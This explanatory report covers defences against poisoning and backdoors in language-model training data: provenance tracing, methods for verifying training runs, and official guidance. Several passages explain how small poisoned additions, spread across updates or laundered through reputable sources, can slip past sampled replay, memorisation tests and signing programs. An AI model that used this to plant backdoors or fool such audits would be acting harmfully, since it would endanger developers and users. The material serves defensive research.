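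Both papers also cover the case where no examples are trustworthy. The developer then has to test the models on data from the same sources, some of which may be poisoned. In a small simulation, removing a poisoned source appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the source's own examples were in the test set. When those examples were also removed from the test set, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. Provenance records make this possible by showing which test examples came from the source.

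Two dishonest sources can still protect each other. In the 2018 paper's simulation, removing a poisoned device lowered measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, because a second device had supplied test examples that favoured the poisoned model. The team proposes retesting every source whenever they find a bad one, but the number of training runs can then grow with the square of the number of sources. In a test on handwritten digits with no trusted data, the method stopped helping once 25% of the devices were compromised.

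A language model's developer can't repeat a large training run for each of millions of websites, but could sort the sites into broad groups and train small models. Backdoors are a harder problem, because Baracaldo and colleagues' 2017 method looks for groups of data that lower accuracy, and a backdoor usually doesn't. Dahme's mislabelled trucks left overall accuracy unchanged, so the method would probably have kept them unless it measured accuracy on trucks separately. The developer wouldn't know what to measure if the backdoor's trigger were unknown.

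An attacker can also disguise the origin of poisoned data by getting a reputable source to repeat it. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which concerns the stored memories of AI agents, cites a computer-checked proof that no defence based on content or lineage is reliable against this kind of laundering. According to that proof, a system has to record the origin of data when the data first enters it. A web crawler can record which site it visited, but it usually cannot determine where the site got its text.

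### Tracing a bad source after an incident

Suppose somebody discovers in June that the tides page contained a poisoned paragraph in March. An investigator starts with the page's capture record and finds every step whose record lists that capture as an input. The investigator then lists the outputs of those steps and repeats the search for each one until nothing new turns up. The list will include datasets, models trained on them, models fine-tuned from those models, and any text the models generated for later training. It should also include filter models, because a poisoned filter can affect data that never contained the page.

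Testers who find a backdoor in a model can also follow the model's records back to the sources of its training data. Stokes and colleagues designed VAMP's records to support this. Each record points to the records of the data, software and models used to make the item it describes.

Records that track only whole shards make the list far too long. Deduplication and shuffling mix documents from the entire corpus, so almost every finished shard is connected to almost every raw one. An investigator would have to suspect every model trained on the corpus. If each document instead keeps a permanent identifier through every step, the investigator can find the few shards that contain the tides page. The identifiers would take up about as much space as a list with one hash per document.

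The developer also needs a record of what the sampling program selected, since it may have left the page out or repeated it several times. Even then, the trace identifies only the models trained on the page. The developer needs further tests to find out whether any of them learned something harmful from it.

Records of checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, can reduce the amount of retraining needed after tampering. C2PA advises giving each checkpoint its own record, which names the previous checkpoint and the training data. If the records also list the data shards used so far, the developer can return to the last checkpoint saved before the poisoned shard was used. If a 30-day run uses that shard on day 10, this saves about a third of the work compared with starting over.

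Tracing is harder when other organisations have used the data. *Attestream* (2026) describes a system in which the supplier and the customer both sign a record of each delivery, and the customer registers every model trained on the data. A supplier who finds poisoned data can look up the affected customers and their models, but the lookup will miss any model that a customer hasn't registered.

Once the investigator has the list, the developer has to stop anyone from using the affected data. The old signatures remain valid, and deleting the records would destroy the evidence. The developer can instead add a signed notice to the log withdrawing approval for the bad shard, and have every training job check for such notices before accepting data. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet worked out how to withdraw approval and rebuild the chain in TAIBOM.

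## Checking that a model was trained on the approved data

The training job recorded 41d7 as the hash of its input in the provenance chain for shard 17. An intruder who controls the training machine could make the job read poisoned documents along with that shard and still record only 41d7. Every stored copy would match its hash and every link in the chain would be valid, but the finished model could have a backdoor. The intruder could also make the job skip approved data, such as the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

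An auditor has to check whether the model trained on the approved data and whether it trained on anything else. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call the first precision and the second recall. They consider recall very difficult to verify, because an auditor who doesn't know what the extra text says can't test the model for it. Recall matters more for poisoning, since a few hundred added documents can be enough to poison a model.

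Researchers have developed four main approaches:

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Data, code, settings and saved versions of the model | A match or mismatch for each repeated part of the run | That the trainer couldn't predict which parts the auditor would repeat |
| Memorisation tests | Declared data and saved versions of the model | An estimate of how much of the declared data the model trained on | That models remember recent text in a predictable way |
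| Zero-knowledge proof | Hashes of the data and weights, and a proof from the trainer | Acceptance or rejection of the declared calculation | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof |
| Attested hardware | Training code and data, inside a protected processor | A signed statement of which code ran | The chip's maker, its firmware and its keys |

### Replaying parts of a logged run

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the "proof of training data", a procedure by which a trainer can convince someone else which data produced a given set of weights. The procedure should nearly always accept an honest trainer's claim and nearly always reject a claim that names a different dataset. Earlier work on "proof of learning" dealt with disputes over who owned a model, and considered only cheats who used less computing power than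 the original training.

In this scheme, the developer gives the auditor the data in the order the model saw it, the code, the settings and the checkpoints saved along the way. Repeating the whole run would be the most thorough check, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined, so the auditor repeats only a few segments between checkpoints. For example, the auditor loads checkpoint 6, trains it on the data declared for the next segment, and compares the result with the developer's checkpoint 7. The error is the distance between the two versions of checkpoint 7, divided by the average distance the weights moved from checkpoint 6. A large error suggests that the developer used different data, code or settings.

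A dishonest trainer might look for a clean dataset that leads to the poisoned weights. They could begin with supposedly random weights that are already close to the poisoned ones, or write documents that push the weights in a chosen direction at a certain point in the run. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues compute the run's random seed from the hashes of all its training data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents, so changing one bit of one document changes both completely. The trainer can't tailor a document to a particular point in the run, because editing the document also changes when the model will see it.

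### Why two honest runs give different weights

Computers round the result of each floating-point calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 makes no difference. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel threads and may combine their results in a different order each time. Repeating a training run with the same data and settings can therefore produce slightly different weights, and the differences can grow over many updates.

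If the auditor tolerates small differences, small amounts of tampering may go undetected. Developers can instead make the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%. The slowdown can be much larger when several GPUs share the calculations within each layer, as they often do for very large models. In that case, fixing the order with existing software reduced the speed of communication between GPUs by 64% to 89%. The auditor may also need the same type of chip as the developer, since another type may round or group the numbers differently.

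### Testing what the model remembers

Choi and colleagues also developed a test that takes less compute because it needs no retraining. Just after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well, and this advantage fades as training continues. To measure the advantage, the auditor subtracts the model's prediction error on the passage from its average error on text held out of training. If the developer's account is true, the result should usually be highest at the checkpoint saved immediately after the model trained on the passage.

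The team tried this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. By testing only 1% of the data, they could recognise invented checkpoints and detect when a trainer had left out as little as 5% of a segment. The tests used about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training. The effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

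Memorisation tests are much less useful for finding undeclared additions. When the team added 5% extra GitHub text or 50% extra web text to one segment, the test showed nothing unusual, because the model had still learned the declared text and an auditor would have had no copy of the extra text to test. However, the weights moved unusually far during that segment. This would have prompted an auditor to replay the segment, and replaying it revealed the change.

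A poisoning attack can be far smaller than these additions. Each segment had about 490 million tokens, so even the 5% addition was nearly 25 million. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents would have been less than 0.1% of a segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't detect additions as small as those used to insert a backdoor. A trainer could also leave out as much declared text as they add, so that the weights don't move unusually far.

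### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a system that records every update to a model's weights after each batch of text. They built it mainly so that researchers could prove claims about their models without revealing their methods, but it could also show a developer whether a training job used undeclared data.

A program on the trainer's machine hashes each batch and records a short summary of the weights, called a sketch, before and after each update. It also hashes the optimiser state, which usually consists of running averages that help determine the next adjustment. The program includes the hash of the previous record in each new record and signs the new record with a single-use key. The weights at the end of one update have to match those at the start of the next, which makes it hard to insert an unrecorded update between them.

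To make the sketch, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns. This might reduce a row of 4,000 weights to 40 numbers. To change the row without changing those 40 numbers, a cheat would have to alter at least 41 of its weights. The more weights a cheat alters, the more likely a random check of a single weight is to find one.

After recording an update, the program uses the record's hash to decide at random whether to replay it. The trainer can't tell which updates will be replayed until it is too late to change their records. In the main tests, the program replayed 1% of updates. For each replay, it restored the earlier weights and optimiser state, ran the declared code on the declared batch, and compared the new sketch and optimiser state with the recorded ones. It also compared one randomly chosen weight. The auditor doesn't need GPUs, because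 the trainer's machines do the replays and a single processor core can check the records. A trainer might restart the run until the replays missed every false update, so the auditor counts an abandoned run as a failure.

The program also computes a simpler hash for every short stretch of tokens in a batch. An auditor can use these hashes to check whether the model trained on the altered tides page, or to look for text that isn't in the approved corpus. But like a published list of document hashes, they would let outsiders confirm guesses about what the corpus contains.

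For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, the system increased running time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

### Attempts to cheat the system

Liu and Sharma tested the system by adding, removing and replacing training text. With 1% of updates replayed, it detected the changes almost every time when the amount of altered text was at levels that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning. But they had spread the altered text evenly through the run, which made it easier to detect. If replaying a false update always exposes it, the odds of detection are the same as for a 1% sample of shards, so a cheat who needed only ten false updates would probably escape.

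All 250 of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents would fit into one batch of the size Choi and colleagues used. If an intruder instead spread them over ten updates to avoid weakening the attack, the program would still have to replay 26% of all updates for a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten, which would increase the computation by about a quarter.

Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a finished model without changing its sketch. They trained a 100-million-parameter model to respond differently to certain texts while trying to keep its other responses and its sketch the same. In some attempts, they restricted the changes to directions that should not have affected the sketch. The sketch still revealed every altered model whose results they report.

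Liu and Sharma then gave the AI agent Kimi K3 a copy of the software and asked it to forge a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. This is only weak evidence that the software is secure, and they acknowledge that they did not carry out a full professional audit.

The biggest weakness is the program that signs the records, because it runs on a machine that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma obfuscated its code, scrambling it so that people can't easily understand it or extract its keys. They assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, copy its code for other uses or modify it without invalidating the record. A trainer who managed any of these might be able to sign a false history of the whole run.

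The paper's mathematical proof of security assumes that the program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The proof doesn't rely on obfuscation, but the 19% slowdown was measured with the obfuscated version, so the proof and the speed figures apply to different versions of the system.

The auditor also needs to know that the starting weights are sound. If a developer fine-tunes a model that already has a backdoor, the backdoor may remain even when every record of the fine-tuning is accurate.

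### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) explains that a trainer can use one to prove that a model was trained correctly on a particular dataset without revealing either. The trainer first commits to the dataset, for example by publishing its Merkle root. If the proof covers every update, undeclared data anywhere in the run will make it fail, so it establishes both precision and recall.

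The trainer usually can't keep the training procedure secret because, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, either the public proof or the program that checks it contains the procedure. Some of the systems the paper reviews save time by proving only a random sample of updates, but like Training Witnesses, they can miss a few false updates.

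Proving a full training run is slow because the proof has to cover all the arithmetic in every update. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove one update of an image-recognition model with 10.1 million parameters. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 model was 12 times as large and trained for 18,000 updates. Even at Kaizen's speed for the smaller model, proving that many updates one after another would take about six months.

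Fine-tuning is more practical to prove when only a small LoRA add-on changes. Peigné and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which takes about 250 seconds to prove one such update for a 13-billion-parameter model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update, depending on the size of the add-on.

In Akgül and colleagues' system, the trainer publishes hashes of the starting model, the dataset and the training rules. Each update's proof shows that every example in the batch belongs to the dataset and that the add-on changed according to the rules. The system combines these proofs into one proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes, which an auditor can check in less than 0.2 seconds. One of their datasets has 200,000 instructions with answers. Going through it once in batches of 64 takes 3,125 updates, and proving them in sequence would take 15 to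 27 hours.

These systems replace floating-point numbers with scaled whole numbers, because the proofs need exact arithmetic. Akgül and colleagues also approximate some of the model's functions. In their tests, this made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 2% to 3%. If a developer trains with ordinary GPU arithmetic, the proof would cover a slightly different calculation from the one the developer ran.

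| System | What it checks | Largest reported model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every calculation in an update | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per update |
| VeriLoRA | Updates to a LoRA add-on | 13 billion, mostly frozen | About 250 seconds per update |
| Training Witnesses | A record of every update and a replay of 1% | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more running time |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds per test |

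*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that every update followed the rules from proofs that a finished model has a certain property. zkLLMPoT provides the second kind. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. The computation needed doesn't depend on the length of training because the proof doesn't cover training. The 131-second figure is an estimate from separate tests of the main operations, using one 512-token passage.

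This kind of proof can stop a developer from exaggerating a model's abilities or quietly testing a different model. It doesn't show which data the model trained on, and Liang and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of provenance. It would also probably miss a backdoor, since the auditor is unlikely to choose text containing the trigger.

### Attested hardware

The trusted execution environments that Atlas uses for provenance records can also protect the training job. If the approved training program runs entirely inside such an environment, checks every shard against the signed manifest, and can't read any other data, the environment's signature is evidence that the model was trained only on approved data. Atlas doesn't fully achieve this, because its evidence only partly covers the GPUs.

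Protecting only part of the training process gives weaker evidence that the approved data was used. In an optional version of a system by Akgül and colleagues, protected hardware confirms that nobody has changed the settings or the program that selects examples, but most of the training calculations happen outside it. They argue that such hardware can't by itself settle disputes about which data a trainer used, and combine it with zero-knowledge proofs.

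Peigné and colleagues object that only a few companies make the necessary chips, so countries that distrust those companies might not accept the evidence. They estimate that developing and deploying chips designed for verification would take six to ten years. These objections matter less to a developer that wants to guard against its own staff, because it already depends on its chip supplier. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating calculations on several different trusted systems, which would make it harder for one compromised design to mislead everyone. The auditor would then have to allow for differences in rounding between the systems.

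### From two GPUs to thousands

Nobody has demonstrated any of these methods on a full frontier training run. Liu and Sharma's largest model had 2.02 billion parameters and ran on two GPUs. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 16,384 GPUs. Saving its weights after each of 100 consecutive updates would take 81 terabytes, more than all of HPLT 3.0, although large computing clusters can store that much.

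Peigné and colleagues have designed a system for models of this size but have not built it. The developer would publish hashes of the data, starting weights and model design before training, then hashes of intermediate results during the run. Separate devices would record the traffic between machines, and an auditor would ask for zero-knowledge proofs of randomly chosen calculations. The team estimates that the system would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training and could be ready for a trial in about three years. They also list 13 unsolved problems, and say they might have to redesign the system if they cannot prove the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. The auditor would check only a sample of the calculations, so a few poisoned updates could go undetected.

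One unsolved problem is how to distinguish sabotage from faulty chips, which sometimes produce wrong answers without reporting an error. The more chips a run uses, the more often these faults could cause an honest developer to fail a replay.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores for its own answers, so much of the training data doesn't exist until the run is under way. Nobody can approve that data beforehand or use it to compute the random seed for Choi and colleagues' method. A developer could approve the prompts and the scoring program in advance, then record each batch of answers as the model produces it. Replaying the updates would show that the model learned from those answers, but the auditor would also have to rerun the scoring program to find out whether somebody had changed the scores.

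## What official guidance asks for and what developers do

Developers can already hash their training data, keep several copies, give each copy its own access rules and record provenance, without waiting for better ways to verify a training run. Most of the main official US and European texts ask for access controls and records of where data came from, but few ask for backups of training data, and none requires a copy that the main storage administrators can't alter.

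### Which texts are binding

The NSA issued its May 2025 guidance jointly with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is advisory and mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

US federal agencies must also protect their own systems with controls from NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). NIST groups some of the controls into three baselines, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. An agency starts from the matching baseline and can add optional controls. The August 2025 release left the baselines unchanged, according to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*. A private AI company must follow the catalogue only if a contract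 or another rule requires it.

NIST is also writing AI-specific advice, none of it final. Its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is a preliminary draft that ranks security measures by priority. NIST planned to publish a fuller draft in 2026, but the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name follows a September 2026 executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

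In a parallel project, NIST is preparing overlays that adapt the SP 800-53 controls to particular uses of AI. In January, NIST (2026) outlined an overlay for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and left controls for AI developers to a later volume. It aimed to publish the first drafts by June and finish the series in 2027. In late October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still offered only a concept paper and the January outline. NIST will let organisations use as much or as little of the finished overlays as they like.

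In Europe, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out requirements, marked "shall", and recommendations, marked "should". National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. A company must meet the "shall" provisions only if it claims to follow the standard, or if a law or contract requires it to. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the UK government would update its AI security code to match the standard.

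The EU's AI Act is binding, but Articles 10 and 15, on data and cybersecurity, apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring. These articles were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have had separate duties since August 2025 and can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet them.

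### Hashes and signatures

NSA gives the most specific advice on integrity checks. It asks organisations to hash their data, sign the originals and every revision, and abort a training run if the database fails its certificate check. If engineers permanently alter an item, for instance by cropping an image, NSA wants them to document the change and store the result as a new entry, which keeps the original available for comparison.

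Control CP-9 in SP 800-53 covers backups. According to Open Security Architecture, a site that reproduces the catalogue, agencies must use cryptography on systems of moderate or high impact to prevent unauthorised people from reading or changing the backups that the agency designates. The control's explanatory text, as quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CP-9 Mappings*, names digital signatures and hashes as suitable methods. An agency that trains a model could apply this to its corpus, but it would first have to designate the corpus as needing this protection.

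ETSI requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they release, so that customers can check what they received. It has no equivalent rule for datasets. ETSI also requires developers to have tools to track, authenticate and manage versions of their AI assets. It does not specify a method, but a signed manifest for each version of a corpus would be a good one.

European law is vaguer still. Article 15 of the AI Act requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. For developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, the code of practice lists checking training data for signs of tampering as a minimum step against sabotage. Neither document specifies hash checks, so a developer might scan the data for suspicious content and consider the duty met, although such a scan can miss an edit that a hash check would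 catch.

### Several copies

The NSA's ten general practices include encrypting data and wiping old drives, but not keeping backups or separately controlled copies. A developer who followed all ten could discover that someone had changed a shard of the training data and have no clean version to restore. Banerjee and Aarne, who are independent researchers, recommend keeping redundant copies that are all tamper-proof and regularly rehashed.

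NIST's draft profile comes closest among the official texts. It advises organisations to keep protected, regularly tested backups of clean training datasets, validated models and configuration files so they can recover quickly from poisoning. NIST gives this advice the second of three priority levels. It also warns that recovery may be difficult if earlier models share the newly discovered flaw. They would share it if the poison had entered the corpus several versions ago.

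The profile refers readers to SP 800-53 for the details of making backups. The moderate baseline in SP 800-53 includes a second storage site, and NIST Mapper, which shows the baselines for each control, lists separate storage for critical information in the high baseline. But an agency can satisfy the separate storage control with another building or a fire-rated container, even if one administrator's account controls every copy.

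Some organisations interpret the control more strictly. Tarleton State University's *CP-9(3): Separate Storage for Critical Information* requires the Texas university to protect sensitive or high-impact information with backups that nobody can change, a backup system that its production networks can't reach directly, or both. An AI developer could apply this rule to a training corpus with existing technology, although the rule isn't about AI.

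ETSI requires developers and operators to write and test a recovery plan, and recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". An operator could do this by going back to an older model, even without any clean training data. ETSI also requires developers to delete "applicable data" when they retire a model. A developer who interpreted that phrase broadly might destroy the only copy of the training data that could explain a backdoor later found in the model's successor.

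### Separate access and two-person approval

All these bodies want organisations to limit who can reach their data. ETSI requires separate environments for developing and tuning models, with no more access than each task needs. NIST's outline suggests giving every training pipeline and monitoring agent its own identity and restricting service accounts to specific datasets. Rules like these prevent an intruder who takes over a tokenising job from also editing the raw data.

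Limits on ordinary accounts don't stop an administrator who controls every copy. SP 800-53 has an optional control for this, CP-9(7). According to myctrl.tools' *CP-9(7) Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*, two qualified people must carry out any deletion of designated backups, and organisations should consider rotating the job among staff to make collusion harder. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* describes a similar option for moving or deleting audit logs.

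Someone who wants to poison a corpus will usually prefer to add or edit documents rather than delete them. Another option in the catalogue, CM-5(4), requires two people to approve changes to chosen components and system information, which is closer to the rule that Ana and Carla follow. No baseline, not even the high one, includes any of these two-person controls, so an agency has to choose to add them.

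NIST's outline for its AI overlay proposes controls on integrity, provenance and who can make changes, but its incomplete list of candidate controls doesn't include backups, separation of duties or two-person approval. NIST assumes that organisations have already implemented its moderate baseline, which covers backups and separation of duties but not two-person approval. If the final overlay also omits it, an agency could follow both and still let one administrator delete every backup.

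### Provenance

Provenance records have the broadest official support. ETSI requires developers to document where and how they obtained public training data and how the model uses it. It recommends recording at least the source, such as a page's web address, and the date and time of capture. ETSI reasons that developers will probably discover poison only after training, if at all, and will then need to check whether a reported attack is in their data. A developer with such records could quickly tell whether it had captured the tides page during the week the page was poisoned.

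NIST's draft gives dataset provenance its highest priority. It also suggests recording the changes that training software makes to data in memory, which a hash of the stored file would not reveal. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage where their data comes from and how they collect, label and clean it.

Only the NSA asks for provenance records to be in a signed, append-only database. It accepts exceptions where such a database isn't feasible or where organisations need to delete old material. Under the other texts, a developer could keep the records in an ordinary database that an administrator can rewrite.

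| Text | Legal force | Hashes or signatures | Several copies | Separate access | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance | Advice | Original data and revisions | Not mentioned | Access limits, but not separate administrators for each copy | Signed, append-only database |
| SP 800-53, moderate baseline | Binding on US federal agencies | Integrity checks; protected backups | Backups and a second site | Separation of duties; two-person approval optional | Optional |
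| NIST's AI profile | Draft advice | No specific method | Backups of clean training data | Access limits, including for AI agents | Highest priority |
| ETSI standard | Voluntary | Required for released model components | Recovery plan | Separate development environments | Required for public training data |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Binding for high-risk systems | No specific method | Not specified | Not specified | Origin and preparation of data |
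| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Checks for tampering, by any method | Not specified | Mainly for model weights | General description of sources |

### Advice that newer research has weakened

The NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them, but only when there are few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that more clean text didn't stop attacks that used few poisoned examples, and Clarke and colleagues found that it strengthened one such attack.

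The agencies also advise operators to treat slow changes in a model's performance as probable drift (the model's inputs gradually coming to differ from its training data) and abrupt changes as a more likely sign of attack. This may help operators detect crude sabotage, but a backdoor can leave ordinary test scores almost unchanged, so an operator who waits for an abrupt drop may never investigate.

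The NSA acknowledges that it can't yet prescribe precise methods for filtering malicious data out of web-scale datasets. It recommends that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled datasets avoid them until there is a better way to establish trust in them. A small company can follow this advice by using a narrower dataset, but a developer of general-purpose language models would have to give up much of its training text.

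### What developers say and do

Frontier developers' public security commitments have focused on preventing theft of model weights. When Anthropic announced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, it described measures to make the weights harder to steal, including a rule that two people must authorise access to them. It did not say who could change the company's training data or whether an outsider held a copy of that data. A company may keep such details private to avoid helping attackers, so customers can't tell whether these protections exist.

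Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will produce the needed research and engineering. They want NIST to write voluntary standards that cover tampering as well as theft and set three levels of protection. The lowest level would defend against groups of about ten experienced people with up to $1 million to spend. The highest would defend against states that can assign 1,000 people to an attack for several years, with a budget approaching $1 billion. The internal-control standards due in January 2027 under the White House accord of September 2026 could meet part of this need, but only if they cover changes to stored data.

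Banerjee and Aarne also propose government-led attack exercises, beginning with one or two volunteer companies. Intelligence agency teams would try to break into the companies' training-data stores. Security firms, given various levels of access, would try to plant backdoors, using a replica of the training system to avoid ruining a real model. By the third year, the government could make participation compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

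A developer can run cheaper tests itself. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples to see whether the filters catch them. An engineer can test hash checks in a similar way, by altering one document in a spare shard and checking that the training job rejects the shard.

Outsiders can learn more from open projects. OpenEuroLLM, for example, has published its plans for automatically updated mirrors, which would protect against a poisoned write only if the host centres also kept older versions.

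The best adoption figures concern public data. Even after Carlini and colleagues' warning, only six of the ten image datasets they studied offered hashes. Fixed versions are often optional. Hugging Face's standard loading software, for example, fetches the newest version of a dataset unless the user requests a fixed one. Two engineers who run the same script a month apart can therefore train on different data without noticing.
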